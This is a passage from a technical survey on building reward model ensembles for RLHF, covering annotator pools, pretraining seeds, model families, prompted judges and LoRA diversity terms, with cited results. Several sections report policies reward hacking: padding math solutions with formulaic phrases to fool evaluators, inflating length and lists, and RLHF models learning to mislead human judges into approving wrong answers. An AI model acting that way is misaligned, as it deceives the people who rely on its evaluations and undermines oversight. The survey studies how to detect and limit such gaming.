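Suppose a user asks what a p-value of 0.03 means. One answer is that there is a 3% chance that the result is a fluke, which is a common misreading. The correct answer is that if there were no real effect, a result at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time. Lay annotators prefer the first answer because it is simple and sounds confident, but a pool of statisticians rejects it.

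Another user asks for comments on a cover letter. A blunt reply and a warm reply contain the same good advice, and a vague reply contains very little. One pool of annotators prefers bluntness and the other prefers warmth.

| Response | One pool's member | Other pool's member | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value, confident and false | 2.4 (lay) | −0.4 (statisticians) | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| p-value, correct | 0.8 (lay) | 1.0 (statisticians) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
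| Cover letter, blunt | 1.6 (likes bluntness) | 0.4 (likes warmth) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Cover letter, warm | 0.4 (likes bluntness) | 1.6 (likes warmth) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Cover letter, vague | 0.6 (likes bluntness) | 0.6 (likes warmth) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the p-value question, the mean selects the false answer and the minimum selects the correct one. For the cover letter, the minimum selects the vague reply, which is neither pool's first choice. A policy trained on the minimum would learn to answer statistics questions correctly but to comment on cover letters too vaguely to be useful. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that training methods meant to respect diverse preferences can still collapse several acceptable answers into one.

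### Studies that model annotators separately

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) went further than one model per pool and predicted each annotator's ratings. Their data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of the 17,280 annotators. A neural network combined representations of the comment's text, the annotator and the groups the annotator belonged to. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that ignored who was rating. A version that used the annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. At least for toxicity, a developer who recruits pools by demographic group alone will capture only a small part of how people differ.

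A moderator chooses the make-up of a twelve-person jury, and the system classifies a comment by sampling many such juries and taking the median verdict. Juries designed by content moderators changed 14% of the classifications. The median protects against bad predictions for a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues note that it protects less against errors that affect most of them.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", which is anything that influences a label but that the reward model doesn't see, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. This counts how many people prefer a response and gives little weight to how much they care. In their example, a chatbot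 advises students on college admissions, and most users come from high-income families who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 5 for the other 20%, it raises average utility by 0.92 but loses 80% of comparisons. A model trained on pooled labels would therefore favor leaving the grant out, whereas an ensemble member trained only on low-income students' choices would favor mentioning it.

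Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on pairs made up of a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, in which a trick prompt had led a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the jailbroken response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

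They then trained a model on both sets to predict a range of possible scores for each response. When they ranked responses by the bottom 1% of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This approach does not require a record of which instructions each annotator received, but a developer who has that record could train one member on each set of labels. The low rate for the harmlessness model suggests that different instructions can produce useful disagreement even when the annotators have the same knowledge, because one pool checks for something the other was not asked about.

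*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the broadest of these datasets, in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven in Asia. In the American sample, the best single model was participants' favourite at most 45% of the time. Rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy, which is a reason to avoid small pools. As Jha points out, only one person rated each conversation, so PRISM has no shared items that could be used to separate noise from real differences between groups.

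Newer reward models often predict the spread of opinion directly. Zhang and colleagues trained models on every annotator's label, not just the majority label, to output a distribution of scores. This made the models better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that predict a mean and a standard deviation. One such model takes less compute to run than an ensemble, but its predicted spread is a poor penalty if most disagreement is about taste.

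Jury learning and PRISM tested only how well a system represents different people. Zhang and colleagues' comparison likewise measured how well models recognize disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues came closest to testing resistance to reward hacking, since the jailbroken responses exploited a weakness of the pooled reward model. But they used fixed response pairs, with no policy searching for new errors.

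### Biases that pools may share

Separate annotator pools are of little use if people in all of them make the same mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. Longer responses also scored higher among PRISM's much more varied participants, although length and other stylistic features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Disputes over verbosity were frequent in Zhang and colleagues' samples, which suggests that people at least differ in how strongly they prefer longer responses.

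People can also reward agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that human judges and a reward model sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a truthful correction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people rated sycophantic responses higher in quality.

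This bias varies widely between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a site where users vote between two responses) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the response that agreed less. This is encouraging for anyone recruiting separate pools of annotators, but the datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the annotators may not be the reason for the difference.

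The best evidence for the objection comes from policies trained on human preferences. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the language models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. A second pool of similar people given the same time would probably have approved many of the same answers.

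### Feedback that errs differently

More careful annotators would have caught some of these errors. Hosking and colleagues had language models write in different styles, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked a subset of the responses themselves.

| Style | Crowdworkers found errors in | Careful check found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
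| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. A member trained on the careful labels should therefore disagree with a crowd-trained member specifically on responses where a confident tone hides an error. The careful check covered only about 60 responses in each style, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance.

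Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regarded expert annotators as the gold standard but could not afford to use them regularly. However, the set of expert labels can be small. If the trend that Aouad and colleagues found holds here, training on 6,000 labels instead of 60,000 lowers the best gold score by only about 11%.

AI judges are cheaper than experts, but their preferences may be closer to the crowd's. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Either the judges share the crowd's preferences or the experts' labels were noisier, as two experts disagreed on the same item half the time. The judges also reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the responses changed. Disagreement caused by response order is easy to produce but not useful. Combining several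 AI judges is not enough. The ensemble in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* averaged four evaluators from different model families, one of them the policy itself, and its accuracy still collapsed late in training.

A written rubric can make an AI judge look for particular errors, but it can also bring back the bias it was meant to avoid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against judges whose rubrics either emphasized or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained on the emphasized versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often, which is a modest effect but one measured after optimization. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have that effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions.

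Automatic checks have the clearest record. In the experiment with four AI evaluators, a comparison with the known solutions revealed the collapse. Such checks only work for tasks with verifiable answers, so they can't be used to judge a cover letter, for example.

None of these experiments trained a policy against an ensemble that mixed pools of human annotators, rubrics and automatic checks. The evidence for mixing them comes from separate measurements of each source's errors. Those measurements suggest that adding one source that can recognize false claims would help more than adding several more pools of lay annotators, who would mostly contribute differences in taste.

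The member trained on the new source also needs a narrower task than the other members. A developer could ask experts only whether a response contains a false claim, train one member on their answers, and set the reward to the mean of the other members' scores, minus 3 if that member flags the response. In the earlier examples, the false account of the p-value then scores far below the correct one, and both useful cover letter replies score above the vague one. The policy can still exploit false claims that the experts miss, such as those in a field that none of them knows.

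## Starting from different pretrained models and architectures

Reward models trained on different annotators' labels usually still start as copies of one pretrained language model. That model has already learned many features of text, and training on a few tens of thousands of comparisons mostly teaches it which ones to reward. The copies may therefore misjudge unfamiliar responses in the same way, despite their different labels. Developers can introduce differences earlier by starting the members from different checkpoints, pretraining runs or model families, or they can use a different kind of evaluator.

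| Where members diverge | Training cost beyond one reward model fine-tuning per member | Cost of scoring a response | Does averaging the weights work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning | None | One model if averaged, otherwise one per member | Yes |
| Pretraining seed | One pretraining run per member | One model per member | No |
| Model family or size | None, if suitable open models exist | One model per member, at unequal cost | No |
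| Kind of evaluator | None; a prompted judge skips the fine-tuning too | One model per member, with longer prompts for a judge | No |

Pretraining new models is by far the most expensive option. Pretraining on a trillion tokens processes about 17,000 times as much text as one pass through 60,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each. Using open models from several developers is much cheaper because those developers have already paid for the pretraining.

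### Different checkpoints, and why weight averaging needs a common start

Before training a reward model, developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model to imitate good responses, and they save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) started their reward models from different checkpoints of a single fine-tuning run, for example after 8,000 and 12,000 steps, a method they call Baklava. They also varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random).

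They then averaged the members' weights instead of their scores. With φⱼ for the weights of member j and M members,

φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

The result is a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than one member, while an ordinary ensemble of six takes six times as much.

Averaging the members' weights only works if they share their pretraining. Suppose two tiny reward models both compute 3 × detail − 1 × flattery. In one, the first neuron detects detail and the second detects flattery. The other was trained separately and has them in the opposite order. If we average the models position by position, both neurons detect an even mixture of detail and flattery, and both have an output weight of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The averaged model computes 1 × detail + 1 × flattery, so it rewards the flattery that both originals penalized. Shared pretraining determines what each neuron detects,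 and fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to change it.

Ramé and colleagues' condition for safe averaging is known as linear mode connectivity. For every mixing share t between 0 and 1,

accuracy of ((1 − t)φ₁ + tφ₂) ≥ (1 − t) · accuracy of φ₁ + t · accuracy of φ₂

"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" found that averaging the weights of two of its reward models gave a model at least as accurate as the two were on average, when tested on summaries unlike the training data. It also cites earlier work in which this failed for networks trained from scratch, even when they began with the same random weights. Baklava, which starts the reward models from different checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, therefore varies the starting points about as much as weight averaging allows, because the models must still share the same pretraining.

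Ramé and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, using small reward models and preference labels from a larger language model. The larger model preferred summaries from a policy trained with the weight-averaged reward model to those from a policy trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Reward hacking still appeared eventually, but later when they averaged more models. To save computation, they compared weight averaging only with ordinary ensembles of two members, so it isn't clear how an ordinary ensemble of six would have done. The main results also do not separate the effect of Baklava from that of the other variations.

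Ramé and colleagues' simplified theory helps explain what averaging the weights removes. Suppose a share p of training runs learns to use some feature. Averaging the models' scores gives the feature influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps a factor of 0.81, while one that 20% learn drops to 0.04. This fits an experiment in which they flipped a quarter of the training labels and found that the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the flipped labels than the ordinary ensemble did.

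A shortcut that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, so weight averaging does not reduce errors that all the runs share. It also produces only one score, so a developer who wants to take the minimum across members or subtract a variance penalty has to keep the members separate.

### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the more compute-intensive option by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for every size and task. They combined these into seed-only ensembles, whose five members share one pretrained model, and pretraining-seed ensembles, which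 have one member from each of the five pretrained models.

On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the 3-billion-parameter models that judged Reddit summaries, average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models differed much more when choosing the best of 16 responses. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same response.

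| Task | Member size | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Members with different pretraining chose different responses on 55% to 61% of prompts. The gap between the two columns was smallest for the largest models, mainly because larger members with the same pretraining agreed less with each other. With models much larger than 3 billion parameters, separate pretraining might add less.

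Two members can choose different responses that are equally good, so it is more informative to compare how they score each other's choices. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the chosen summaries was 2.21 higher than for random ones. The increase was 1.96 when members from the same pretrained model scored those summaries, and 1.68 when members with different pretraining did. The detectable overestimate was therefore 0.25 with shared pretraining and 0.53 without it. Shared pretraining hid more than half of the detectable error, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that it had made the members of their ensemble too similar.

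This extra variety also improved the chosen summaries. Each ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries by its members' mean score. The next table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored that pick higher than a summary from the starting policy.

| Member size | Single model | Seed-only ensemble | Pretraining-seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
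| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, separate pretraining cut the share of losses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10.0%. In dialogue with best-of-32 sampling, the three win rates at that size were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

Size mattered at least as much as variety, though. One 3-billion-parameter model did about as well on summaries as five separately pretrained models of 770 million, which have 3.85 billion parameters between them. One 770-million-parameter model easily beat five of 220 million. Someone with very small members should probably make them larger before adding more of them. (In dialogue, the five 770-million-parameter models did slightly better than the single large one, by 79.2% to 77.9%.)

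The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, to compare responses. Its comparisons confirmed the advantage of separate pretraining for the best of 64 summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in dialogue. Both kinds clearly beat single models.

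Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy moves much further from its starting point, and lowering the KL penalty lets it move further still. As it does, true quality should rise if the reward model is sound and fall if the policy is mostly exploiting the reward model's errors. The scores below are the larger T5 model's averages for summaries as λ, the weight on the KL penalty, fell from 0.03 to 0.01.

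| Member size | Single model | Seed-only ensemble | Pretraining-seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

With the smallest members, quality fell in every setup, though it fell least with separate pretraining. The benefit is clearest in the middle row, where quality fell slightly with a single model and with a seed-only ensemble but kept rising with the pretraining-seed ensemble. At 3 billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble were nearly equal. Separate pretraining also made little difference when the reward was factual consistency, probably because all the members gave high scores to very short outputs.

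A developer with all 25 models could average the weights of the five that share each pretrained model and use the five averages as an ensemble. Scoring would take the same compute as with any five-member ensemble, but each member should contain less noise from fine-tuning. Neither Ramé and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues tried this combination.

Few developers can afford to pretrain five models just to score responses. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models. This removes the pretraining cost for research on T5 models of these sizes, but not for anyone who needs stronger ensemble members.

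### Errors that separate pretraining left in place

Even the pretraining-seed ensembles rewarded some bad habits, and the most puzzling is the growing use of lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data contained lists, so the labels offer no obvious reason for the members to favor them. Yet lists reached about 50% for the policy trained on the ensemble and for policies trained individually on three of its five members. The other two members may have rewarded lists less strongly, but this ensemble used the mean, which lets three high scores outweigh two moderate ones.

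The problem is easier to trace in summaries, because annotators slightly preferred longer ones and ones that copied more from the original post. Reinforcement learning greatly amplified both preferences. The length of the summaries and the amount of text they shared with the post both doubled.

Eisenstein and colleagues say these errors occur because ensembles tend to express too little uncertainty far from their training data. Suppose that the summaries in the preference data have 20 to 40 words and that annotators slightly prefer the longer ones. Three members learn to add 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 points per word. For a summary of 80 words, 50 above the average, they add 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 points. The members disagree more than they would at 40 words, but the minimum still adds 2 points and the mean minus one standard deviation adds 2.1, so every rule leads the policy towards summaries that are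 much too long.

New pretraining seeds change the slopes a little in this example. A member's slope would probably become negative only if that member learned from different preferences or had different knowledge from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble members differed in neither way, because they shared an architecture, a preference dataset and a source of pretraining text.

### Different model families

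Models from different companies differ in architecture, training data mix and much else, so it seems reasonable to expect their errors to differ too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) checked this by taking multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues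 knew of no public connection between them.

On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to how often two models agreed on their errors, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

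Part of this pattern may come from faulty answer keys. If the key to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the true answer, and the comparison will count that as a shared error. The pattern is still a concern when building an ensemble, because the strongest available models are the natural choice of members. Although they make fewer errors, a larger fraction of those errors may be shared.

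Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A reward model from the same family as the policy may therefore be especially likely to score the policy's wrong answers too highly, which is a reason to include at least one ensemble member from a different family.

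Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from such variety. Nine language models from seven families classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

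k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

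A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge was more accurate than the vote, at 84.2% versus 77.7% and 91.2% versus 88.7%. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kohli found an effective number of about 2.0 on preference pairs from RewardBench as well.

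The error correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the choice of judges matters more than their number. Three judges whose errors all correlated at 0.16 would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, slightly more than the whole panel of nine. A developer could measure these correlations on a few hundred labeled examples and choose the judges whose errors correlate least. The developer would first need to set a minimum accuracy, because a judge that answers at random would also have weakly correlated errors.

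These results come from fixed questions, and few experiments directly compare families in reward models. Afrin and Shihab audited reward models from three families, but both of their two-member panels came from one family, so they could not compare same-family pairs with mixed-family pairs. A good test would compare an ensemble of five separately pretrained members from one family with an ensemble of five equally accurate members from different families, training a policy against each.

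### Four families against one policy

The experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* comes closest to such a test, although it used prompted language models instead of trained reward models. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved school mathematics problems. Four evaluators then received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The evaluators were the policy itself, which changed during training, and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes".

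Averaging log-probabilities is already a fairly cautious rule. If all four evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.95, the reward is −0.05. If one of them gives it 0.01 instead, the reward falls to −1.19, the same as if all four had given 0.30. A single evaluator that firmly rejected bad solutions and accepted good ones should therefore have kept the policy from learning to produce bad ones. Yet accuracy collapsed just as it had when the policy alone evaluated its solutions.

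The policy had learned to write formulaic solutions that most evaluators accepted. In the runs with a single evaluator, it repeated its final answer many times or added empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers compare the evaluators' weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. A question that invites a "Yes" could cause this weakness in models from any family.

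The evaluators were small, they all received the same question, and one of them was the model in training. Larger evaluators with different questions might have delayed the collapse. One could be asked to find the first mistake in the solution, while another solves the problem independently and compares the results. These changes would require fewer resources than adding a new model family. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse, which helped much more than adding evaluators did.

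### Combining reward models with prompted judges

A trained reward model learns its standards from preference pairs, while a prompted judge relies on its general training and on written instructions. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 model did. PaLM 2's ratings showed win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point, in cases where the T5 model's ratings showed less of a problem. This suggests that a prompted judge would add useful disagreement to an ensemble of reward models trained on the same preferences. But no policy was optimized against PaLM 2, and the mathematics experiment shows how badly prompted judges can do when a policy is optimized against them.

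Judges can also take a lot of compute. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled 16 outputs from PaLM 2 for every comparison, eight with the responses in each order, to limit the effects of order and chance. A judge that only compares pairs also needs a reference response to give a reward. The developer could use a response from the starting policy as the reference and the new response's share of wins as the reward.

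The members' scores will then have very different scales. A reward model's score can be any number, a judge's probability of "Yes" lies between 0 and 1, and a rating may be a whole number from 1 to 10. It helps to convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can also be any number. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, whereas their plain logarithms, −0.105, −0.010 and −0.001, would make three rather different judgements look almost the same.

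The routine correction with an offset and a scale factor has a drawback when members are this different, because a member that scores at random ends up with the same spread as a good one. If the developer has labeled pairs, a better method is to find the multiplier aⱼ that makes member j's score gaps predict the labels best:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(aⱼ · (sⱼ(y⁺) − sⱼ(y⁻)))

where sⱼ is the member's original score. Multiplying by aⱼ gives a score gap of 1 the same meaning for every member. For a member that scores at random, aⱼ will be close to zero, and the developer should remove that member to avoid false disagreement about good responses.

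Multiplying ratings by a constant can't correct a scale with uneven steps. If a judge gives nearly every response a 7 or an 8, the step between those two ratings may represent a much larger difference in quality than the step from 3 to 4. Afrin and Shihab suggest isotonic calibration, which replaces each rating with a value on a common scale and never gives a higher rating a lower value. For example, the developer could collect human verdicts on 1,000 responses and find that people approved of 20% of those rated 6 or below, 50% of those rated 7, 80% of those rated 8 and 90% of those rated 9 or 10. These percentages would then replace the ratings. For a score with no upper limit, the usual form of this method gives everything above the highest calibrated score the same value. A policy then gets no extra reward from pushing the score past that point, but the member can no longer distinguish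 among the very best responses.

All of these corrections depend on the responses used to fit them. Training moves the policy away from those responses, so members whose scales matched at the start may not match later. The developer should therefore periodically label a small sample of the policy's new responses and refit the corrections.

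## Adding a diversity term without new data

Reward models in an ensemble can differ because they learned from different annotators or started from different pretraining runs or model families. A developer with only one base model and one set of preference labels has to get variety from the training itself, usually by adding a diversity term to the training objective. This term favors members that have different weights or make different predictions. It is most needed in ensembles that save compute by sharing nearly all of their weights between members.

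### Several heads or several adapters

Most of a reward model is a large network, the trunk, which turns a response into a few thousand numbers called features. The scalar head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A multi-head ensemble has one trunk and several heads. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* describes ten heads of 2,048 weights each on a frozen Gemma-2B model. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, while ten separate models would need about 90 GB.

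The heads share every feature, so if a true claim and a false one produce the same features, every head gives them the same score. The mean of several heads is also no better than a single head, because an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The extra heads help only if a rule uses the spread or minimum of their scores. On a frozen trunk, the spread tends to shrink with training, because the Bradley-Terry loss is then convex (bowl-shaped) and pulls every head towards the same solution. The heads differ longest in their weights on features that hardly vary in the training pairs, because those weights stay close to their random starting values.

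LoRA (low-rank adaptation) gives members more freedom. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and d columns and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the correction has 131,072 weights, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. The rows of A determine which directions in the layer's input affect the correction, and B determines how they change the layer's output. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapters have no effect until training changes B.

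An ensemble of k members has the following sizes, where T is the number of parameters in the trunk, H the number in a head, and D the number in one member's adapters.

| Ensemble | Parameters | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(T + H) | The pretrained starting point |
| LoRA adapters | T + k(H + D) | The frozen trunk |
| Heads | T + kH | Every feature |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared all three methods with three members each, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. With best-of-n, for n up to 200, the LoRA ensemble and the separate models did best. In reinforcement learning they could not load three separate models at once, so they compared only the other two. The policy trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions,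 and the one trained with the heads scored 4.20 ± 0.10, a difference that could easily be chance.

These results used the mean score, which reduces the heads to one averaged head. The two ensembles were also trained differently. Adapters alone worked poorly on a trunk that had not been trained to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole trunk on one preference dataset and then trained the adapters on another. The adapters could diverge only in the second stage, and they all shared any errors the trunk learned in the first.

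Heads look better when the policy is trained on the minimum of their scores. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three heads together with their shared trunk, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against them. The policy's gold score was similar to that of a policy trained against three separate models, and neither score declined as it did with a single reward model. The heads needed one pass through the preference data, while each separate model had three. The gold model was a larger version of the same base model, OPT, so it may have missed errors common to that family.

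No published result seems to compare heads and adapters trained on the same data when the ensemble's reward is the minimum of its members' rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026) does put the two in a common framework, and its heads are small multilayer networks, whose mean does not reduce to a single linear head. Developers can also make adapters differ more without a diversity term. In *POETS* (2026), which studies policy ensembles, both raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 and bootstrapping increased the differences between members. It is unclear whether this holds for reward models, for which Gleave and Irving found little benefit from bootstrapping.

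Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, built the variety into a single reward model by making eight copies of certain blocks. One copy was always active, and a router chose two, four or six of the other seven for each token, depending on the version. After training, they averaged the copies back into one ordinary model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base, the versions with four or six routed copies generally led to higher gold scores in reinforcement learning than either an ensemble of four seed-only members or a weight average of three models. The gold score still fell after its peak, and reward hacking was clear when the always-active copy had a weight of only 0.1 in training and averaging. As with other weight averaging, the merged model has no disagreement to use as a warning.

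### How UP-RLHF spreads the adapters

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that disagreement in a plain LoRA ensemble was a poor measure of uncertainty. They suspected the members were too similar, so they added a term to make the adapters differ more. Their method, UP-RLHF, trains the ensemble as follows.

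1. Give each of the N members its own adapters. For each adapted matrix, stack the members' A matrices on top of one another to form a taller matrix S with N × r rows.
2. Calculate the singular values of S, which measure how far its rows extend in each independent direction. Their sum is the nuclear norm, ‖S‖∗. The square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm, ‖S‖_F, which measures the overall size of the weights.
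3. Divide the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm, and average this ratio over the adapted matrices.
4. Train the members to maximize the preference likelihood and the ratio together:

log σ(r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻)) + μ · ‖S‖∗ / ‖S‖_F

Here r̄ is the members' mean score and μ sets the strength of the diversity term. Zhai and colleagues want a high rank, meaning many independent directions, but rank is very hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm, a standard substitute. Dividing by the Frobenius norm prevents larger weights alone from raising the term.

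Suppose two members each have an A matrix with a single row of length 1. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values of S are √2 and 0, so the nuclear and Frobenius norms are both √2 and their ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1. The nuclear norm is then 2 while the Frobenius norm is still √2, so the ratio rises to about 1.41.

The ratio lies between 1 and √(N × r), and it starts near the top of that range because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. For five adapters of rank 16 in a layer of width 4,096, the expected ratio at the start is about 8.92, and the maximum is 8.94. The term can therefore add very little diversity at first. It can only stop the rows from turning towards the same directions while the members learn from the same labels. It also rewards perpendicular rows within one adapter, which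 does not separate that member from the others.

### What the diversity term improved

The smaller reward model, an OPT model with about 350 million parameters, learned to judge summaries using a gold model's labels. The larger, Llama2-7B, learned to judge dialogue using human labels. Each ensemble had five members. The table shows accuracy on test pairs.

| Base model | One fully fine-tuned model | LoRA ensemble | LoRA ensemble with diversity term |
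|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, about 350 million | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.685 | 0.710 | 0.720 |

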